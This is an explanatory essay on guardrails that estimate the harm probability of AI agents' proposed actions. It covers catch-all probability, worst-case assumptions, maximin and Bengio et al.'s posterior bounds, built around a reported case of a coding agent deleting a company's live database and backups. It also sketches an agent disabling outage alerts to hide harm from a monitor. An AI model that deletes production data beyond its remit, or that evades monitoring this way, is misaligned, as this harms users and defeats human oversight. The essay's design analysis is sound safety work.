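# Assuming the worst about unexplained probability when approving AI actions

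## What is unexplained probability, and what does assuming the worst about it mean?

In AI safety, a guardrail is a check that approves or blocks each action an AI system proposes before the system carries it out. Some guardrails estimate how likely the action is to cause harm and approve it only if the estimate is low enough. The estimate can draw only on the explanations of the world that the software represents, and the true explanation may not be among them. To allow for this, a designer can set aside some probability for "something else", called the unexplained probability and written ε. The designer must then decide how dangerous "something else" is. Assuming the worst means counting all of ε as probability of harm.

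Checks on single actions are already in everyday use. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sends each of its tool calls through a classifier that looks for irreversible or destructive actions and for actions aimed outside the user's environment. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks when the classifier blocks a call. What a system does after a block is its fallback. In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) describe a design that uses explicit probabilities. An agent proposes to install a software patch, a separate predictor estimates the chances that the patch will interrupt an essential service or open a new weakness, and the deployment software compares these estimates with thresholds fixed in advance.

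### A deletion, with numbers

In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that sells software to car rental firms. According to Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the agent deleted a storage volume on the assumption that this would affect only staging, the copy of the system that developers use for testing. The deletion erased the live data too, along with the backups, which were on the same volume. The episode threw the business into chaos for 30 hours. The company has since recovered the data, as Leib reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026).

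Suppose a probabilistic guardrail had stood between such an agent and the cloud provider. Its designers must first define the harm it is meant to prevent as a yes-or-no event. In this example, the harm is that live customer records become unavailable. If the designers had chosen permanent loss instead, the PocketOS deletion would not have counted as harm. The numbers from here on are illustrative.

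A modelled hypothesis, or theory, is an account of the world that gives a definite probability of harm for each action. This guardrail has two. Under the first, only staging depends on the volume, so the probability that deleting it causes harm is 0. Under the second, the live system also uses the volume, which might hold current bookings or only old logs, and the probability of harm is 0.5. Before looking at anything specific to this volume, the designers give the first hypothesis a prior probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1.

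The guardrail then reads the volume's configuration record and finds an entry that would appear 88% of the time if the volume served staging only, and 8% of the time if the live system shared it. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the matching percentage, which gives 0.792 and 0.008, and rescales the two products so that they sum to 1. The resulting posteriors, the probabilities after accounting for the data, are 0.99 for the staging-only hypothesis and 0.01 for the shared volume.

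The modelled harm probability, h(a), is the average of the hypotheses' harm probabilities for action a, weighted by each hypothesis's posterior probability. Here it is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The guardrail allows an action if this estimate is no higher than the approval threshold, C. If C is 0.01, the deletion goes ahead. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of check a posterior predictive guardrail.

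### The hypothesis with no predictions of its own

Neither hypothesis covers a scheduled job that copies every deletion from staging to the live system. That possibility and everything else the designers left out belong to the catch-all hypothesis, which states that none of the modelled hypotheses is true. Once someone describes the scheduled job and works out how likely harm would be if it existed, it leaves the catch-all and becomes a third modelled hypothesis. Philosophers of science call this "shaving off" a new hypothesis from the catch-all.

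Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, give an example that shows why someone would want a catch-all. A food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She considers two hypotheses. If the kitchen takes the required precautions, each dish has a 1% chance of infection, and if it does not, the chance is 20%. All five tests come back positive. If she began with equal priors, Bayes' rule gives the careless kitchen a posterior of about 0.9999997. Yet even in a careless kitchen, five positives had a probability of only about 3 in 10,000, and the inspector starts to suspect that her test strips are contaminated. Her posterior compared only the two hypotheses she started with, and both fitted the data badly.

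The catch-all has a probability like any other hypothesis, but it doesn't determine how likely the observed data are or how much harm an action would do. Wenmackers and Romeijn identify a hypothesis with the probabilities it gives to possible evidence, so the catch-all is the set of all probability assignments that don't belong to any modelled hypothesis. Some of these assignments make the observed data nearly certain and others make them nearly impossible, so the set doesn't give the data a single probability. It doesn't give a single figure for harm either, because deleting the volume is disastrous under some unlisted explanations and harmless under others.

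This leaves two gaps in the calculation. The first is the value of ε. Suppose the designers give the catch-all a prior of 0.01 and reduce the other two priors so that all three sum to 1. To update ε on the configuration record, they need x, the probability of that record if the catch-all is true. Bayes' rule gives ε = 0.01x / (0.792 + 0.01x), which is about 0.0013 if x is 0.1 and about 0.011 if x is 0.9. The catch-all doesn't determine x. The second gap is the probability of harm if the catch-all is true, which the designers also have to choose.

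### One formula and three ways to fill it in

Call that number r, the assumed residual harm rate. The guardrail's overall estimate for an action a is then

U(a) = (1 − ε)·h(a) + ε·r

and it approves the action when U(a) ≤ C. The first term covers the case in which one of the modelled hypotheses is true, and the second covers the case in which none is.

The formula is a common notation for comparing proposals, not all of which use it. The closest match is from outside AI. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) discusses safety reports for particle accelerators. It splits the probability of a catastrophe into the part that arises if a report's argument is sound and the part that arises if it is not, which gives an equation of the same form. Its "not sound" case is somewhat wider than the catch-all because it includes calculation errors, and a guardrail can miscalculate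 h(a) even when the true theory is on its list. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues have no ε because they assume that the true theory is among those the system considers. A later design, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), compares the predicted harm from an output with the predicted harm from abstaining. Its safety guarantee is relative to the posterior, and the paper leaves open whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

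**Ignoring the remainder** means setting r = h(a), so the two terms add up to h(a) and ε drops out. This happens by default when someone rescales the modelled posteriors to sum to 1, though few people would defend it as a belief about unknown explanations. Wenmackers and Romeijn develop a deliberate version, "silent" open-minded Bayesianism, in which every probability is conditional on one of the explicit hypotheses being true. The statistician Dennis Lindley took much the same position in a discussion published in 1962, part of which appears in Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2017). Lindley said that other hypotheses may have probability ε and that his distribution was conditional on the remaining 1 − ε. George Barnard replied that the normalisation then depends on ε, which could be anything up to 1, and that the choice of letter "has an emotional significance".

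Barnard's complaint matters more for a guardrail than for most scientific work. A scientist comparing two theories needs only the ratio of their posteriors, which does not depend on ε. A guardrail's threshold, such as C = 0.01, is meant to limit an absolute probability, but h(a) is a conditional one.

**An intermediate rate (0 < r < 1).** Ord and colleagues consider a report that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. They suppose a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. They also answer the objection that extra uncertainty could just as easily lower an estimate as raise it. In the notation used here, U(a) is higher than h(a)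 exactly when r is, and almost any r will be if h(a) is tiny.

An intermediate r needs some support, and many philosophers doubt that there could be any. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson collects their statements and disagrees. Someone who receives a wrapped book from a lover of experimental literature has good reason to think it is neither a novel nor a collection of poems, even if they can't say what it is. So one can know something about the catch-all without knowing what is in it. Likewise, designers with a long record of surprises in similar databases might have grounds for an r well below 1, depending on what the record shows. A new kind of system may have no such record.

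**The worst case (r = 1).** The worst-case assignment treats harm as certain whenever the catch-all is true, but using it doesn't require believing that harm is certain. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) suggests a way to understand this, although it uses degrees of membership in place of probabilities. It puts bounds on how good or bad the outcome could be in an unlabelled "none of the above" state, instead of guessing a distribution over outcomes. For a yes-or-no harm, the only bounds available without further knowledge are 0 and 1, so the true overall probability lies between (1 − ε)·h(a) and (1 − ε)·h(a) + ε. Setting r = 1 means acting on the top of that range.

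In the deletion example, h(a) = 0.005 and C = 0.01. The table gives U(a) for two sizes of unexplained probability, using r = 0.1 to represent the intermediate choice.

| Assumed residual harm rate | ε = 0.004 | ε = 0.006 |
|---|---|---|
| r = h(a), remainder ignored | 0.00500, approve | 0.00500, approve |
| r = 0.1 | 0.00538, approve | 0.00557, approve |
| r = 1, worst case | 0.00898, approve | 0.01097, block |

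The action is blocked in only one cell. Under the worst-case assignment, it is blocked once ε exceeds about 0.00503, so a difference of 0.2 percentage points in ε, which is hard to estimate, can decide whether the agent may proceed. When ε is 0.006, the deletion is blocked only if r is above about 0.84.

The worst-case assignment adds about ε to every small estimate. If ε is the same for every action, the ranking of actions from safest to riskiest does not change, and the rule works like a stricter threshold. For example, with ε = 0.006, an action passes only if h(a) is at most about 0.004, instead of 0.01. If ε is larger than C, no action passes.

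### The other rule that people call "worst case"

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a different kind of caution in their 2024 paper, which appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025. They ask the reader to picture a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' harm predictions works like a vote, in which the correct member may be outvoted. Acting on the highest prediction avoids this, because it cannot be lower than the correct member's.

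Real theories are not equally plausible, so the guardrail needs a rule for which ones to consider. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior probability and include a theory if its posterior is at least a cutoff, α, times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The guardrail then blocks the action if any included theory gives a harm probability above C. They prove that, under certain conditions, including that the true theory has positive prior probability, the highest harm probability given by any included theory is very likely to be at least as high as the true one.

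In the database example, the shared-volume hypothesis has a posterior of 0.01 among the modelled hypotheses. With α = 0.005, the maximum rule includes it, the maximum is 0.5, and the guardrail blocks the deletion even if ε is zero. With α = 0.05, the rule excludes it, the maximum is 0, and the deletion goes ahead even if ε is 0.006, the value at which the averaging rule with r = 1 blocks it. The two rules can therefore disagree in either direction. The maximum rule guards against a dangerous hypothesis that is modelled but has too little weight to move the average. A search over modelled hypotheses, however pessimistic, doesn't account for a dangerous hypothesis that nobody modelled, and adding ε guards against that.

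## Why would anyone assume that unexplained possibilities are harmful?

Setting r = 1 is the most pessimistic choice, so designers need a reason to prefer it to 0.1 or 0.5. They could argue that nobody can justify a lower value, that a disaster is far worse than a delay, or that a capable agent tends to settle on actions whose harm the guardrail can't detect. Each argument supports a higher r, but not by the same amount.

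### Nobody can justify a lower number

If the designers in the deletion example set r at 0.1 and the real figure is 0.9, they underestimate the danger. Setting r at 1 is the only way to be sure they don't.

Statisticians face the same problem when data are missing. Suppose a company audits its past deletions and finds that 0.6% of the logs have disappeared. Among the surviving logs, 0.5% of deletions did harm. The overall rate of harm is then 0.497% if every lost case was harmless and 1.097% if every lost case was harmful. The upper figure is U(a) with r = 1, for h(a) = 0.005 and ε = 0.006. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, calls this kind of range agnostic and recommends starting with it, because every assumption that narrows the range makes the conclusion less credible. A common shortcut is to assume that the missing cases resemble the observed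 ones, which corresponds to r = h(a). Manski thinks this is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. He also reports that the statistician William Cochran helped propose a worst-case treatment of missing survey answers in 1954 but later decided that the resulting error figures were too large to be useful. A guardrail's designers are worse off than this company, because they can't count ε as it can count its missing logs.

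The approval threshold of 0.01 lies within the range from 0.00497 to 0.01097, so the designers still need a rule for choosing. The best-known pessimistic rule is maximin, which comes from Abraham Wald, the founder of statistical decision theory. It picks the action whose worst outcome, across all possible states of the world, is least bad. If w(a, s) is the value of taking action a in state s, the rule picks the a that maximises the minimum of w(a, s) over all s. Wald thought this reasonable when a prior distribution "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter".

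The rule needs a complete list of states, and Manski points out that decision theory cannot handle states that nobody has listed. If harm is defined as yes or no, the designers can complete the list without knowing what the catch-all contains, by adding "the catch-all is true and harm follows" and "the catch-all is true and no harm follows".

Applied to the whole list, though, Wald's rule is useless as a guardrail. It forbids the agent from deleting the volume because bookings could be lost, whether the shared-volume hypothesis has a posterior of 0.01 or one in a billion. The designers have good probabilities for part of the problem, and the rule discards them.

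*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986; published in a journal in 1989) starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Two urns each hold 100 balls, all red or black. Urn A has 50 of each colour, and the mix in urn B is unknown. A correct bet on the colour of a ball pays $100. People tend to be indifferent between the colours but prefer betting on urn A. No single probability of drawing black from urn B can explain this, because preferring to bet on black from A implies that black has less than an even chance in B, and the same reasoning applies to red, yet the two chances must sum to 1. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people consider a set of probabilities for urn B and value each bet by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives. They prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms behaves as if following this rule,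 known as maxmin expected utility.

The worst-case assignment follows in a few lines. Let b be the value of completing the action and D the loss if it causes harm, and let blocking be worth 0. If harm has probability r under the catch-all, the expected utility of approving is

b − D·[(1 − ε)·h(a) + ε·r]

If ε and the posteriors are fixed and r can be anything from 0 to 1, the expression is lowest at r = 1, because it falls as r rises. The designers should therefore approve the action if (1 − ε)·h(a) + ε ≤ b/D. This is the rule from the previous section with C = b/D. Choosing a threshold of 0.01 means treating the harm as 100 times as bad as completing the action is good.

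The same derivation shows that maxmin expected utility sets r to the highest harm rate the designers treat as possible. This is 1 only if they set no lower ceiling. If they could defend a ceiling of 0.3, r would be 0.3.

Dempster–Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, gives the same number. It lets someone assign probability mass to a set of outcomes without dividing it among them. Here the modelled hypotheses put a mass of (1 − ε)·h(a) on harm and (1 − ε)·(1 − h(a)) on no harm, and the remaining ε goes to the undivided set "harm or no harm". The belief in harm is only the mass committed to harm, which is 0.00497 in the example. The plausibility of harm is all the mass compatible with harm, including the whole of ε, which is 0.01097. The two methods agree because Dempster–Shafer belief functions belong to a class of non-additive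 probabilities, described by Gilboa and Schmeidler, for which the expected utility of an act equals its minimum over a set of ordinary probabilities. The Dempster–Shafer calculation is therefore the same argument in another notation and shouldn't count as a second one.

The argument's weak point is the step from ignorance to pessimism. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes two standards for choosing between actions. By the stricter one, an action is better than another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the set. Approving the deletion is better than blocking it if r is 0.1 and worse if r is 1, so this standard doesn't rank either option above the other. Only the second standard, which compares the minimum expected utility of each option, ranks them.

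The key axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires someone who is indifferent between two bets to like a mixture of them at least as much as either. Someone who tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on red or black from urn B has exactly an even chance of winning, whatever the urn contains, and many people find that attractive. But this preference reflects their attitude to uncertainty, and someone who doesn't share that attitude hasn't overlooked any evidence.

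Even people who are averse to ambiguity may not be nearly averse enough to justify assuming the worst. If the chance of drawing black from urn B can be anything from 0 to 1, every bet on urn B has a worst expected value of $0. Someone who judges bets by their worst expected value would then choose an urn with one winning ball in 100 over urn B. Ellsberg's example involves a preference for even odds over unknown odds, which a range of 0.4 to 0.6 would explain just as well, so it doesn't support using the full range.

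A traditional alternative, the principle of insufficient reason, gives each case equal probability when we have no reason to favor one. If the cases are harm and no harm, r is 0.5 and the guardrail approves the deletion unless ε is above about 0.0101, twice the limit under r = 1. I don't think this is much of an improvement, because r depends on how we divide the cases. If we split harm into "bookings lost" and "payment records lost", the same principle makes r two in three.

 

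A harder problem for the argument is that the catch-all leaves open both r and x, the probability of the observed data if the catch-all is true, and ε depends on x. If ignorance is a reason to take the worst value of r, it is equally a reason to take the worst value of x, which is 1. In the deletion example, this raises ε from its prior of 0.01 to about 0.0125, which is above the threshold, so the guardrail blocks everything. More data would raise ε further. It would be about 0.13 after 20 independent configuration records of the same kind, all pointing to staging only, because the modelled hypotheses make any particular run of 20 records fairly improbable while x stays at 1. Designers who keep ε small have therefore made a judgement about what the catch-all predicts. They may have grounds for that judgement and none for a judgement about r, but they can't defend r = 1 by saying that nothing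 is known about the catch-all.

### A disaster costs more than a delay

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes pessimism about unknown probabilities from a policy of giving more weight to worse outcomes. The second approach is based on the stakes. An engineer spends ten minutes checking a volume if the guardrail wrongly blocks the deletion, but a company loses its customer records if the guardrail wrongly approves it.

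John Rawls worked out when stakes like these justify maximin. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagines people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing what position they will have in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls thought maximin rational when three conditions all hold: the choosers have little or no basis for estimating probabilities, they can accept the worst outcome of the maximin choice and care relatively little about doing better, and every alternative could have an outcome they could not accept. Rawls later wrote that the first condition plays only a minor role.

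Stephen Gardiner adapted these conditions to environmental policy in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), adding that the outcomes must be realistic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, Gardiner argued that the resulting principle fits cases where people already agree that precaution makes sense, such as buying insurance. In his view, people who disagree about climate change mostly disagree about whether the conditions hold, for example about which outcomes are unacceptable. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes the fit and argues that a collection of precautionary practices from navigation better matches people's intuitions.

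An action guardrail only partly meets the conditions. Its designers have posteriors for the modelled hypotheses, which they would be foolish to ignore, and lack probabilities only for the possibilities inside the catch-all. The worst-case assignment is therefore pessimistic only about the catch-all.

Whether the designers can accept a block depends on what happens instead. If an engineer spends ten minutes checking the action, that is a tolerable minimum. If the agent is trying to install an urgent security patch, a block leaves the system exposed, and there may be no safe minimum to fall back on. Critics of precaution make the general point that refusing to act has dangers too. Repetition also matters. Rawls relied heavily on the fact that his choosers decide once and can't revise their decision, whereas a guardrail may apply its rule to 5,000 actions in a day. If each action takes ten minutes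 to check, the total is more than 800 hours. Gains that are negligible in a single case can add up to most of the reason for having the agent.

Whether a guardrail meets the condition that the alternative be unacceptable depends on the harm its designers have named. The PocketOS outage was painful but temporary, and businesses knowingly take risks of that size. A guardrail for an automated laboratory that could release a dangerous pathogen would easily meet the condition.

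Gardiner's realism requirement is the hardest to meet. It is meant to stop people from taking precautions against any catastrophe they can imagine, so someone has to judge whether a threat is credible. Nobody can do that for a threat that nobody has described. Once an engineer does describe one, it can leave the catch-all, and the worst-case assignment no longer applies to it. The best available reply is that people can judge a class of threats without knowing its members. For example, undocumented links between databases are common enough that "some link we don't know about" is a realistic danger. But this reply creates a problem, because anyone who knows enough about the class to call it realistic probably also knows something about how often its members do harm.

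The economist John Harsanyi (1975) made the classic attack on maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* He describes a New Yorker with two job offers. One is tedious, badly paid and in New York. The other is excellent but in Chicago, and taking it means catching a plane the next day. The worst outcome of the New York job is a dull life, and the worst outcome of the Chicago job is death in a crash. Maximin therefore requires the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job would be. By the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street. Harsanyi argues that it is irrational to let behaviour depend entirely on an unlikely disaster, regardless of its probability.

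Defenders of Rawls and Gardiner can answer that their conditions exclude this case, because there are good statistics on plane crashes and the New Yorker cares a great deal about the difference between the two jobs. Harsanyi anticipated this answer. He granted that maximin sometimes gives sensible results, but said that it does so only when maximising expected utility would do about as well, and that when the two rules differ, maximising expected utility is always better.

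The worst-case assignment avoids the problem in the Chicago example for a different reason. It multiplies the disaster by ε. If the New Yorker gives a probability of one in a million to dangers of flying that no statistics capture, then setting r = 1 adds one in a million to the estimated chance of death, and the New Yorker still takes the flight. The disaster's influence shrinks with ε, which is what Harsanyi asked for. His complaint still applies inside the catch-all, where r stays at 1 no matter how strong the reasons are to think that most unlisted explanations are harmless.

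His remark about expected utility also points to a flaw in the argument from stakes, which is that the approval threshold, C = b/D, already reflects the stakes. Suppose the harm is 10,000 times as bad as completing the action is good, so that C is 0.0001, and suppose the modelled hypotheses give no chance of harm. With ε = 0.006, the guardrail blocks the action as soon as r exceeds about 0.017. Expected utility is cautious enough here without maximin, at least as long as there is some limit to how bad the harm can be. High stakes are a reason to set C low, but they aren't evidence of how often unlisted explanations lead to harm. Designers who raise r to 1 because the harm is severe are counting its severity twice. Anyone who wants to give severe outcomes more weight than their probability warrants would have the same reason to do so for the modelled harms, and so to inflate h(a) along with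 r.

### Selection favours harm that the guardrail can't detect

The remaining argument rests on facts rather than attitudes. A guardrail checks actions that an agent has chosen, and the agent's way of choosing can make hidden harm more common among them than in a random sample of possible actions.

In the most worrying version, the agent works against the guardrail directly. Bengio and colleagues describe a guardrail that detects harm through one feature of the situation, which is reliable except in a few conditions that are hard to reach. An agent can steer towards those conditions and cause harm that nothing records. For instance, a programming agent might switch off the outage alerts before deleting a volume. Bengio and colleagues raise this possibility as a way to study tampering, but they did not measure it.

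The effect doesn't require any intent to deceive. Suppose the catch-all is true, and a hidden job copies some deletions to the live system. An agent whose task is to cut storage costs has 1,000 candidate actions, all of which look safe under the modelled hypotheses, but ten of them would trigger the job and delete live records. The agent scores the candidates by how much money they save. Deleting large volumes saves the most, and those volumes are also the most likely to be in use. If half of the ten harmful actions get the top score, but only 1% of the 990 ordinary ones do, the top group contains 5 harmful actions and about 10 ordinary ones. An action picked at random from that group has about a one in three chance of being harmful, compared with 1% for one picked at random from all 1,000.

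The result depends on the ratio between the two rates. The odds of hidden harm start at 1 to 99, and a harmful action is 50 times as likely as an ordinary one to reach the top, so the odds become 50 to 99. The table varies the rates and shows how large ε must be before the guardrail blocks the original deletion, with h(a) = 0.005 and C = 0.01.

| Ordinary actions reaching the top score | Harmful actions reaching the top score | Chance that the chosen action is harmful (r) | Guardrail blocks if ε exceeds |
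|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.01 | never blocks |
| 1% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.058 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.34 | 0.015 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.83 | 0.0060 |
| none | 50% | 1 | 0.0050 |

Selection also weakens the best evidence for a low r. Designers might set r at 0.01 because surprises rarely did damage in years of deletions by human engineers. But those engineers weren't searching thousands of options for the highest score, so their deletions were closer to the random candidate than to the chosen one. *‘We simply do not know’*, which discusses John Maynard Keynes's views on uncertainty, raises a similar but broader doubt about whether the harmlessness of past innovations is a reason to expect AI to be harmless.

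Selection can also make harmful actions rarer than 1%. If the hidden harm would spoil the agent's own task, for example because the agent needs the live database to finish, harmful actions will tend to score badly and be selected less often. The PocketOS deletion is weak evidence about which pattern is more common, because it looks more like an ordinary mistake than the result of a search for high scores.

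Selection raises r to 1 only if no harmless action gets the top score. That could happen if the task has no harmless solution, or if the agent wants to do harm and knows about a danger that the designers missed. Rawls described maximin as choosing as if an enemy were going to assign one's place in society. If the agent really is an enemy, the worst case is a sensible forecast. Otherwise, selection can raise r far above the base rate and still leave it well below 1. With ε = 0.006 and the one-in-three rate from the example, U(a) is about 0.0070 and the guardrail approves the deletion. r would reach the 0.84 needed to block it only if fewer than about one in a thousand ordinary actions got the top score.

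## Does a worst-case bound over plausible theories cover theories outside the model?

The maximum rule needs no value for r, but its bound does not cover dangers that nobody has modelled. Bengio and colleagues prove that the rule bounds the true probability of harm, even when an agent searches for actions that the guardrail misjudges. But their proofs assume realizability, which means that the true theory is among the modelled ones and has a positive prior probability. If this assumption fails, the bound can be far too low, and more data can make the error worse.

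In the committee example, if the correct member is absent, the others may all predict a 1% chance of harm when the true figure is 90%. The theorems take the worst case over theories that are plausible given the data, rather than over committee members, so the proofs have to show that the data are unlikely to make the true theory look implausible.

### Independent observations

The simpler theorem covers observations that are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The list of theories can be countably infinite, but no two theories can make identical predictions. Under these conditions, a 1949 theorem by Joseph Doob implies that the posterior of the true theory tends to 1. From some point on, it is larger than the posterior of every other theory.

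The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the harm probability the theory assigns to the proposed action. It selects the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's harm probability as its bound. Suppose the true theory has posterior p and harm probability g, and the selected theory has posterior q and harm probability m. The selected theory has the largest product, so qm ≥ pg. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, p ≥ q, and therefore pm ≥ qm ≥ pg. Dividing by p gives m ≥ g, so the bound is at least the true probability of harm.

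The theorem doesn't specify how many observations this takes, and the bound can fail in the meantime. Suppose one theory has a posterior of 0.9 and a harm probability of 0.01, and the true theory has a posterior of 0.1 and a harm probability of 0.05. Multiplying posterior by harm probability gives 0.009 for the first theory and 0.005 for the true one, so the guardrail selects the first and reports 0.01 when the true harm probability is 0.05.

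How quickly the true theory gains probability relative to a rival depends on the relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between them. If the true theory gives observation z the probability T(z) and the rival gives it R(z), the relative entropy is the sum over all z of T(z)·ln(T(z)/R(z)). It is zero when the theories predict the data identically and grows as the rival predicts worse. Each observation adds this amount, on average, to the logarithm of the true theory's odds against the rival. It therefore takes many observations to distinguish two theories that predict nearly the same data, even if they disagree completely about harm.

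### Observations that depend on each other

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because they depend on its past actions. For this case, Bengio and colleagues adapt a result from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), a paper on a system that learns to copy a demonstrator. They show that the true theory's posterior is unlikely to fall very far, but no longer that it approaches 1.

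The proof tracks the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior. Suppose the true theory assigns a 50% probability to a warning appearing in a server's log on any given night, and its only rival assigns 80%. Both theories start with a posterior of 0.5, so the reciprocal is 2. A night with a warning lowers the true theory's posterior to about 0.385 and raises the reciprocal to 2.6. A night without one raises the posterior to about 0.714 and lowers the reciprocal to 1.4. Under the true theory, the two outcomes are equally likely, so the average reciprocal afterwards is still 2.

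This works for any list that includes the truth. Let A(z) be the posterior-weighted average of the probabilities that all the theories give to observation z. If the true theory's posterior is p, Bayes' rule changes the reciprocal from 1/p to A(z)/(p·T(z)). To find the average of this over all possible observations, we weight each value by the probability of z, which is T(z) because the true theory generates the data. T(z) cancels, leaving the sum of A(z)/p. The A(z) sum to 1, so the average is 1/p, exactly where the reciprocal started. (It is lower if the true theory rules out observations that a rival allows.)

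A quantity that never rises on average is a supermartingale. By an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939, a non-negative supermartingale has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare the supermartingale to a share price. If the price never rises on average, nobody can expect to profit by buying a share and waiting for it to reach 20 times its purchase price, so the chance that it ever does is at most one in 20.

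Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. For example, if the prior is 0.2 and δ is 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the posterior never falls below 0.01. Bengio and colleagues also construct cases in which the posterior falls to about this level with probability δ, so no general argument could give a much higher floor.

### From the posterior to a bound on harm

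The theories that pass the maximum rule's cutoff form the plausible set. The rule multiplies α by a combined posterior that is never more than 1, so any theory with a posterior of α or more is in the set. The main theorem follows from this. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set permanently, so the highest harm probability in the set is always at least the true one.

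Suppose an agent wants to delete another storage volume, and the guardrail has three theories about what the live system keeps there.

| What the live system keeps on the volume | Posterior | Harm probability | Posterior divided by the combined posterior of this row and those above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Old logs | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.33 |
| Current bookings | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

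With α = 0.05, all three theories are in the set and the bound is 0.2, but raising α to 0.15 removes the bookings theory and lowers the bound to 0.005. If the approval threshold is 0.01, the guardrail blocks the deletion at α = 0.05 and approves it at α = 0.15. The posterior-weighted average is 0.0221, so the "worst case" at α = 0.15 is less than a quarter of the average.

The protection a given α offers depends on the true theory's prior. If the three theories started with equal priors, the true one stays in the set with a probability of at least 85% when α is 0.05 and at least 55% when α is 0.15. If its prior was only 0.1, the lower bound is 50% when α is 0.05, and the theorem gives no guarantee when α is 0.15.

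Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior probability of the true theory. Designers have to estimate that prior without knowing which theory is true, and the paper says it has no general guidance for doing so. Setting α extremely low to be safe makes the search harder because the set can contain more theories. When the leading theory has a posterior of 0.6, the maximum is 10 theories if α is 0.05 and about half a million if α is one in a million.

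Still, the guarantee is strong where it applies, because it covers every moment and every action at once. The previous section described an agent that chooses the highest-scoring of 1,000 actions and so tends to pick those with hidden harm. This selection can't break the bound if the true theory is in the plausible set, because the maximum rule includes that theory's harm probability for whichever action the agent picks. The guarantee also doesn't weaken when the guardrail checks 5,000 actions a day. But a real guardrail would only approximate these calculations, and Bengio and colleagues list loopholes in the approximation as an open problem.

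### What fails when the true theory is missing

The proof for independent data relies on the true theory eventually having the highest posterior. If the true theory is not on the list, its posterior stays at zero however much data arrives. The last step then shows only that 0 ≥ 0, and dividing by p is impossible.

In the other proof, the cancellation fails because it requires the data to arrive with the frequencies that one of the listed theories predicts. Suppose warnings really appear on half of all nights, but the guardrail has only two theories, one that predicts 80% and one that predicts 20%, each with a posterior of 0.5. A warning changes the reciprocal of the 80% theory's posterior from 2 to 1.25, and a quiet night changes it to 5. The reciprocal therefore rises on average, from 2 to 3.125, so Ville's inequality doesn't apply.

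Bengio and colleagues use an example of this type to show that the posterior may never settle. Each warning multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% theory by four, and each quiet night divides them by four. The odds are therefore 1,024 to 1 in favour when there have been five more warnings than quiet nights, and 1,024 to 1 against when there have been five fewer. The difference between the two counts is a random walk, which reaches every value, positive or negative, infinitely often. As a result, the guardrail will sometimes assign nearly all its probability to one false theory and sometimes to the other. If only one of the theories implies that an action is dangerous, the guardrail will keep switching between approving and blocking that action, even though nothing about the server has changed.

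A missing theory is a worse problem than a badly chosen prior. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), a review of the field, makes this point for models with finitely many parameters, where the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate. More data can make up for too small a prior on the true theory, but not for that theory's absence from the model.

The bound may still hold by luck. If the true chance of harm is 0.15 because of something nobody modelled, the bookings theory's figure of 0.2 covers it for as long as that theory stays in the set. The guardrail needs only one plausible theory that is pessimistic enough about this action, but the theorem gives no reason to expect one when the true theory is missing.

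### Close to the data but wrong about harm

Bengio and colleagues remark that, with independent data, if the true theory is not on the list, the posterior concentrates on the listed theories with the lowest relative entropy from the truth. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves a result of this kind for a wide range of models. One might hope that a guardrail whose list omits the true theory would at least settle on the listed theories closest to it.

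Relative entropy measures how well a theory predicts the observations, but the guardrail needs information about harm. In the first deletion example, the configuration entry had an 88% chance of appearing under the staging-only hypothesis and an 8% chance under the shared-volume one. Suppose the true explanation is the scheduled job that nobody modelled. The entry then has an 85% chance of appearing, and deleting the volume has a 90% chance of making live records unavailable.

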